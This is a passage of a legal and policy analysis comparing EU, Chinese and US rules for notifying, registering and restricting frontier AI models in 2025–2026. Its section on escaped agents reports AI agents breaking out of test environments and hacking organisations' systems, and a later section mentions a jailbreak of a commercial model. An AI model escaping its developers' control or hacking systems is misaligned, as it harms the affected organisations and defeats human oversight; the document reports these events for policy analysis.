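The European Union's notice rule for large models has applied since August 2025, more than a year before New York opened its register. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company developing a very large model must report it to the European Commission. A company selling AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring will have to register the product before selling it. Neither filing counts as proof that the company met its safety duties. The Act relies on technical standards and a code of practice for that.

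### Notice of the largest models

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a general-purpose model reaches the level of ability that the Act associates with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has reached that level. The two weeks start earlier if the provider already knows that the model will reach it. Providers usually do know, because they have to allocate the computing power in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

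The 70-day run in the earlier examples would pass 10^25 operations on its third day. If the developer reserved the chips on 1 April for a run starting on 1 May, it knew then that the model would pass the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 April. A developer that noticed only on 3 May, as the run crossed the threshold, would have until 17 May, when three quarters of the training would still remain. Under the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the same run could have finished before the developer had to report it.

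The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test, which for most models means the compute figure. Article 52 does not require safety results, so the Commission learns early that a model is coming and roughly how large it is, but not whether it is dangerous.

A provider can contest the classification when it gives notice. It has to show that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider might argue that it spent 2 × 10^25 operations on an experimental training method that worked badly and produced a model no better than much smaller ones. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but it does not require the provider to wait for that answer before training or releasing the model.

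The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. This could cover some capable models that a compute threshold misses. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months.

### Releasing a model without notice

Under Article 52, a developer that releases a model without notice breaches the duty to notify, but the release itself is lawful. The EU chemicals law REACH, by contrast, forbids the release of a product that officials have not heard of. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the "relevant provisions" of the Act, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A failure to notify can therefore lead to a large fine.

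Article 101 does not list the relevant provisions, but Article 52 is probably among them, because it states that the provider "shall notify" and Article 101 exists to penalize providers of general-purpose models. A developer could argue that Article 52 is excluded because its title is "Procedure", but that argument is weak.

A developer with sales of $10 million a day could be fined up to about $110 million. At the 30% chance of detection used earlier, the expected cost is about $33 million, against $2 million for filing. But the Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and a late notice about a harmless model would probably draw a small fraction of the maximum fine. At the same chance of detection, filing is still cheaper if the developer expects to be fined more than about $6.7 million if caught.

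A developer also gains little except time by not notifying the Commission. Its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks come from the model's classification, so they apply whether or not it gave notice. If the Commission learns of the model in some other way, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

### The register of high-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, separately from the model inside it. Some uses, including many in hiring, education and credit, make a system "high-risk". Article 49 (*EU AI Act*) requires the provider of a high-risk system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service. A frontier developer that also sold a recruiting tool built on its own model would notify the Commission of the model and register the tool.

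The Commission runs the database under Article 71, and most of it will be open to the public, as *EU Database Registration Requirements* notes. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. No official has to approve an entry before the system goes on sale.

Article 49 sets a deadline for registration, much as California sets one for publishing a transparency report, but the AI Act also provides for enforcement against the product. Under Article 83, a national authority that finds a high-risk system unregistered must tell the provider to correct this. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Registration is therefore close to a precondition for lawful deployment. Providers can meet it by filing alone, and those that fail to register have a chance to do so before customers lose the product.

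The AI Act requires providers to register a CV-sorting program before selling it, but it has no such rule for general-purpose models, including the frontier model that might run the program.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 49 of the Act requires providers to register systems that have a sensitive use but that the providers have judged not to be high-risk, for example because the systems perform only a narrow clerical task. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have dropped this requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

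The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the registration requirement but shortens the form. It calls keeping systems that providers have assessed as not high-risk in the database "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers no longer have to submit a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available. They must still write down their assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it.

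This seems a reasonable trade. The public can no longer read a company's reasons for claiming an exception, but officials can see from the entry that it has claimed one. Without the entry, they would not know whose assessment to request.

The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, but left the starting date for registration unclear. The classification rules and requirements for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The registration duty is in a part of the same chapter that the postponement does not mention, so on a literal reading it began on 2 August 2026. But no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the better reading is that the duty has no practical effect until December 2027.

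### Standards and the Code of Practice

Under the Act, authorities must presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. The rules on high-risk systems were postponed partly because these standards were late.

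The EU presumes compliance when a company has followed the relevant standard, whereas US pesticide law presumes it when a product is registered. The EU approach avoids rewarding a developer for filing an empty or misleading form. However, the presumption is only as reliable as the standard, and nobody can use it until the standard exists.

For general-purpose models, the main guide so far is the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has less legal effect than a standard. According to the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, although Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that an approved code does. A provider may still demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

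Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer properly tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the Commission would have to show why the tests still fell short of the law. If the developer had followed the Code instead, it could offer this as evidence for the Commission to weigh with everything else. The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission would find it awkward to reject a method from a code it had called adequate.

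Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send a Model Report on each new model with systemic risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the risks the developer identified, the tests and safeguards it used, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it first supplies an interim one. The Code does not let officials delay the release while they read the report.

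A Model Report contains far more information about a model's dangers than an Article 52 notice does. The EU's most useful filing on frontier safety is therefore one that companies have promised to make but that the Act does not require in this form. Like California's published frameworks, it can also be used against the companies that file it.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with those in the Code. It warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would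 not sign. A year later, the Commission reported that most relevant providers had signed.

### Whether the power to withdraw a model depends on notice

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It also lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised serious concern. The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the representatives of foreign companies.

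Article 93 does not mention the notice under Article 52, so the Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal does not depend on that notice. The Commission can ask for the recall of a model even if its developer filed the notice correctly, and can do the same for a dangerous model that it discovered on its own.

It is less clear whether the Commission could have a model withdrawn only because its developer gave no notice. The Commission could argue that Article 93 requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate. The developer would answer that recalling a harmless model for lack of notice is neither necessary nor appropriate when the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. The developer has the better argument, unless it withheld notice to hide a danger, in which case the danger would be the reason for the recall.

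Under Article 93, the Commission can only request a recall, but it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of annual turnover, which is about 11 days' sales. A developer with a very profitable model might be tempted to pay, although the Commission could presumably bring a new case if the developer kept refusing. The Commission can also negotiate, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, it can make the offer binding and close the matter.

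The Omnibus gives the AI Office a stronger power over most finished products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. The Office can order the withdrawal of a product that breaks the Act's rules for AI systems, and it can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it disobeys. For the developer in the example, that would be up to $500,000 a day. The Office can also use this power whether or not it has been notified of the model, but only if the product breaks the rules, and a dangerous ability in the underlying model might not count as a breach.

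Notification matters mainly because officials learn from it which company to question and when. They may learn of a training run before it starts, but Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission stop a run, and restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern models on the market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the notice rule, the Commission could not impose fines and relied on talks with developers about their compliance. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered officials access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to access to its Mythos model.

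Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce requests for documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act and evaluations under *Article 92*. In an evaluation, the AI Office or outside experts can examine a model through its programming interface or source code. A company that refuses either, or gives misleading information, risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The detailed procedures, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August.

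The AI Office is larger than most of the offices that American laws would create, but not large for the task. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that in July the EU announced 38 more staff for the office and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints about its developer.

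The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. The other asked companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and had skipped the informal talks, to explain how they comply with copyright rules. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as putting the first group at about 10 companies and the second at about 20, but Mondaq reports more than 30 in the second group.

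These requests concern what companies do, and no case about a missing notice has become public. There also seems to be no public count of notified models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no such list appears to be available. The 10 or so companies in the first group give a rough idea of how many developers are involved. The number of models is probably several times higher, since Epoch AI had counted 33 above the threshold in mid-2025. However, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

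The missing list weakens the rule, and fines cannot make up for it. Without the list, a bank could not check whether its supplier had notified a model, as in the scheme of McKernon and colleagues. Nor could researchers notice that a model had been left off, or rivals complain about the omission.

### The escaped agents and the research exemption

The first serious test of the Act concerns AI agents that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's case is the Hugging Face hack, which California's law had not required it to report. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had wrongly left the model connected to the internet, and the model broke into the systems of three organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the incidents before disclosing them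 publicly.

The companies first supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that officials asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments. It dates the replies to 24 November.

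On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers.

The companies' best defence is that the Act may not cover what happened. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a separate article excludes such work from the Act's scope. That article does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", but the exception for real-world testing fits this case poorly because OpenAI had meant to keep its test cut off from the internet.

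In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading is hard to find in the text, because the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers "placing on the market" a model, and a developer whose model breaks into a company's servers has not offered it to anyone.

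Bloomberg's sources suggest a stronger argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. Both companies already had such models on the EU market. The exemption for work before release would be a weak defence if an escaped model was one of these or a modified version of one, but a much better defence if it was a prototype that no customer had used.

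The outcome will also affect the notice rule. If a model in training is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, a developer could claim that it has nothing to notify until release. But the Act requires notice once a developer knows that its model "will" meet the test, and this reading would make that duty almost pointless. The Commission also tells providers to notify when they know they are developing such a model. A company that intends to keep a model for its own use has a more plausible claim, because it will never put that model on the market. If the courts accepted that claim, the Commission would have no right to notice of purely internal models.

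## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

Chinese companies have had to file details of some AI systems with the government since March 2022, more than three years before the EU's notice rule applied. There are two main procedures, which English accounts often treat as one because both are called *bei'an* in Chinese, usually translated as "filing" or "registration". A company files an algorithm after launching the service that uses it, but files a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, before the public can use it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs both procedures with its local offices.

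### Filing an algorithm after launch

The older procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms, translated into English by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The rules cover algorithms that rank search results, choose videos, dispatch delivery drivers or generate content. A provider has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that it could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. A 2023 regulation extended the duty to AI-made voices, images and similar content, and to the companies that supply the technology for them, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

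The provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days after its service starts. If the documents are complete, officials must grant the filing within 30 working days and publish a number, which the provider displays in its app. A video app could therefore run for about eight weeks without a number and still comply with the filing rule.

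On paper, algorithm filing is a reporting duty, but it carries penalties. A provider that doesn't file gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can temporarily stop it from posting new content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). They can also cancel a filing based on false documents.

### Filing a generative AI service before launch

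The second procedure is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm procedures. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) explains that, in practice, the CAC applies these requirements through a separate filing for generative AI services. A company must complete the filing before offering its service to the public, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*.

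A company in Beijing that wants to release a chatbot it has trained must apply through the local cyberspace office and submit a report assessing the chatbot's safety. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) set out what the assessment had to cover. A more detailed national standard, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its text, it supports filing and registration.

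The company must first check its training data. It may not use a source, such as a website, if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors then read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

Assessors then test the chatbot itself, drawing on a bank that must have at least 2,000 questions and cover 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright and privacy breaches, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, puts the sample at 1,000 questions, so a chatbot could give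 100 unacceptable answers and still pass.

A sample of that size separates good chatbots from bad ones quite well. A chatbot that answers acceptably 92% of the time would pass about 99 times in 100, and one that does so 88% of the time would pass about 3 times in 100. But the company can write the questions itself, so the result depends on how hard it makes them.

The standard also requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, assessors ask 300 of them and expect the chatbot to refuse 95%. The standard requires at least 500 more questions that the chatbot should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything political.

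The local office passes the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes the service's name and filing number. A company that completes the filing does not have to launch the service. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, and an analyst told Global Times that the release date was still unknown.

### A lighter procedure for apps built on filed models

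Many companies build an app on someone else's model without training their own. If the app directly uses a model that has already completed the filing, the company only has to register the app with a local cyberspace office. Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, explains that officials normally don't examine the model's training again, though the company needs its own safety and privacy measures. Once registered, the app gets a "launch number". Registered apps include an insurance assistant, a hospital's health service and the customer service bot of the ride-hailing company Didi.

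Retraining the model can move a company from this registration to the full filing. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, writing prompts or connecting a document database usually doesn't trigger the full filing, but substantial fine-tuning may. No public rule specifies how much fine-tuning is enough. Developers can calculate whether they meet a compute threshold, but a Chinese company that has fine-tuned a filed model may have to ask its local office which procedure applies.

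### Numbers and waiting times

Both lists grew quickly in 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. Later totals appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) for February, Mondaq for April, Sabio for June and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) for August. The latest are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

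| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are counts of filed services, not of models or companies, as ABC Color points out. One developer can file several services, and most of them are probably far from the frontier.

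The CAC completed 497 full filings in the first ten months of 2026, about as many cases as the EPA receives under US chemicals law in a year. But the CAC's announcements list only successful applications, not those that failed or were still pending, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it refuses.

Few figures on waiting times are public. Beijing had 216 filed models by February 2026, more than any other place in China, and officials there said one-to-one guidance had cut the average time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Even two months is longer than the 30 working days in the algorithm rules, although the average may include time that companies spent correcting their papers. A two-month wait would cost a developer about $600 million in sales if its finished model would earn $10 million a day. Most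 Chinese applicants would lose far less, and a company can prepare its papers while it is still finishing the product.

### How platforms check the numbers

An app that uses generative AI must show the name of its model and a filing or launch number, either prominently in the app or on its product page. An app store can ask for this number and look it up on the official lists before accepting the app. The store needs to check which kind of number it was given, because a company that built its app on a filed model can truthfully display the model's filing number without having registered the app.

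Officials also tell platforms to remove products that have no filing. In 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office had 15 large platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the shopping site Pinduoduo, remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning faces and voices without consent. By June, platforms in the city had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents for various violations, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. This resembles the buyer verification Hadfield proposes, except that a few large platforms do the checking instead of every business customer.

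A national campaign that began in April 2026 made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets. By July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents. The total includes other violations, such as harmful content, so we can't tell from it how many merely lacked a filing. Mondaq describes an unnamed company that added a filed model to its own product and assumed it didn't need to do anything more. Local inspectors disagreed and ordered it to correct the problem.

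The campaign may have persuaded other companies to register or file. Local offices registered about 24 apps a month from January to April and about 71 a month from May to October. Over the same periods, full filings rose from 30 a month to 63. Some of the increase probably reflects a growing number of AI products, and there is no comparison group, but local registrations, which companies most often overlooked, grew faster than full filings.

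### What inspectors found behind the filings

The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau inspected services that had been filed or registered during 2026. It reported on 6 December that more than 60% of the companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. One leading developer had left the training and vetting of its data labellers entirely to a contractor. More than 200 services had not met general cybersecurity requirements.

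The bureau did not publish how many companies it inspected, how it chose them or how serious the problems were. Still, the figure suggests that approval before launch does not ensure that a company handles data properly afterwards, even though the filing process examines training data. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports that the bureau describes filing as an admission procedure, not a proof of safety. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, the bureau also warns that inspectors may count a written safety policy against a company that cannot show it followed the policy. Filing in China can therefore allow a provider to launch a service without protecting the provider in later inspections.

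### What the system leaves out

China's filing duties do not depend on computing power. A small public chatbot can need a full filing. The Interim Measures exclude research, development and internal use as long as the company offers no generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it only among its own staff without filing anything under them. The CAC therefore may not learn from its register about a training run, or about a powerful model that a developer has not released.

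The meaning of "public" is uncertain when the customers are businesses. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) describes two readings. Under the first, a service is not public if it is for a few named companies and only their employees can use it. Under the second, a provider serves the public if it sells a standard service to any business that wants it, or if its customers build the model into their own products. The second reading seems safer for a provider to follow, since many people could use the model in both of these cases.

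The tests have a similar gap. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone build a weapon, hacking, or a model evading its developer's control, though a general heading for content prohibited by law might cover some of this. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for such dangers, because a single answer could do great harm.

The rules apply to foreign services that serve people in China. The CAC can have other bodies block noncompliant foreign services. The foreign companies that have filed did so through a legal entity in China.

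A separate procedure covers exports of AI technology. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, with almost automatic approval for open-source releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed registration for open-source release and licensing abroad. The procedure covers only technology transferred out of China, so it does not replace the CAC filing or apply to a model that a company keeps in China.

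### Registration or licensing

Hadfield, a legal scholar, describes China as having "registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots". This description fits the algorithm filing better than the generative AI filing. Officials must grant an algorithm filing if the documents are complete, whereas under the generative AI filing a chatbot's data, answers and refusals must meet pass marks, a requirement absent from the register Hadfield proposes.

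The term "registration" fits the system's legal form, because several ministries issued the Interim Measures and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules. The CAC has also completed filings for a wide range of companies, which might suggest that it rarely rejects serious applicants.

Lawyers and officials who describe how the system works come closer to calling it a licence. An earlier article on Mondaq calls the security assessment a pivotal step in entering the market, and the Public Security bureau's phrase "admission procedure" means much the same. Their description is more accurate for the full filing, because a company must wait for officials to judge its service and cannot launch by default if they are slow. The lighter registration is harder to classify because it is a condition of launching an app, but local offices probably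 vary in how closely they examine each one.

China's experience gives some support to the fear that filing rules turn into licensing. Within 18 months of the first algorithm filings, the CAC was requiring approval before launch for a new class of products. It did this without a new statute, under rules that referred back to the algorithm procedures. The 2022 rules had already required the same kinds of provider to complete a security assessment, as a separate duty. The CAC later combined that assessment with a filing and required both before launch, much as opponents of registration elsewhere predict officials would do.

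The algorithm filing did not itself become a licence, and providers still file it after launch. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the government a new reason to act, and the CAC might have required approval for chatbots even without an algorithm register. The CAC's main concern is political content, and the 2022 rules already required online news services to have a permit. A government without that history of controlling publication might not have required approval for chatbots.

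Later, apps built on filed models got a simpler procedure and Beijing shortened its waits, while the 2026 campaign pursued companies that had ignored the rules. A statute may eventually settle the filing's legal status. The law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 newsletter reports that the government is speeding up work on an AI law. The wording of the 2023 rules is probably the most useful warning for American drafters. The rules required an assessment without stating who had to be satisfied with it, which left the CAC free to decide that a launch needed its approval. New York's section 1428 gives officials much less room to impose such a requirement.

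## The 2026 US restrictions on model releases and the proposals that followed

In June 2026 the US federal government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries, to take two leading AI models off the market. It did this although it had no register of AI models and no statute for stopping a release. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme.

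### The voluntary order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company first gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own systems. The White House responded with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to devise classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", so the threshold depends on a model's capabilities, not its training compute.

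Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Trump had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders objected, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does.

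The framework is milder than a reporting duty because a developer that ignores it breaks no rule. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that companies that stayed out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

Under the order's best-known clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but the clause does not stop them from using powers they already have, which a later section expressly preserves. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

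### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable before release and approved its deployment.

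At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

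Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that foreign military intelligence might obtain.

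Neither provision fits the letter well. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. The legal basis is weakest for remote access, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it, and Commerce had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software in this way is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that many members thought the law did not yet cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considered the government's legal framework plausible, at least at first sight.

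In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because the letters imposing the controls do not go through the process used for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This leaves the members' question about the 2018 Act largely unanswered.

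No court answered the question either. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access returned.

### What the two sides said had happened

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relates, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

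Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding. It said that the bypass had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company later reported that eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

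Most of the published technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders with Amazon's report to check. If the claim is right, the controls removed little danger, because anyone wanting that kind of help could have used a different model. The government may have had unpublished evidence. Kessler told the committee that officials had assessed the risk themselves.

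The politics make the motive harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the June letter. Commerce had published no standard for dangerous models, so nobody could check whether it was holding Anthropic to the same standard as other companies.

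### How the controls ended

Commerce negotiated an end to the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of organisations, and let the company's foreign staff use it. Fable remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

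On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them altogether, and Fable returned the next day. His letter recorded three undertakings by Anthropic, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026): to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these undertakings. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

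Anthropic had also added a filter that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Such access was voluntary under the executive order, but Anthropic's promise came alongside an undertaking on future models that Commerce could enforce by closing the company's service again.

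On a Friday evening in June 2026, officials took only hours to close a service used by millions. The earlier economic argument had assumed that they might hesitate to do so. They had more trouble keeping it closed, as customers, members of Congress and security experts objected. A developer earning $10 million a day would have lost about $180 million over the roughly 18 days of the closure.

### OpenAI's limited preview

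While the restrictions on Anthropic were still in place, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

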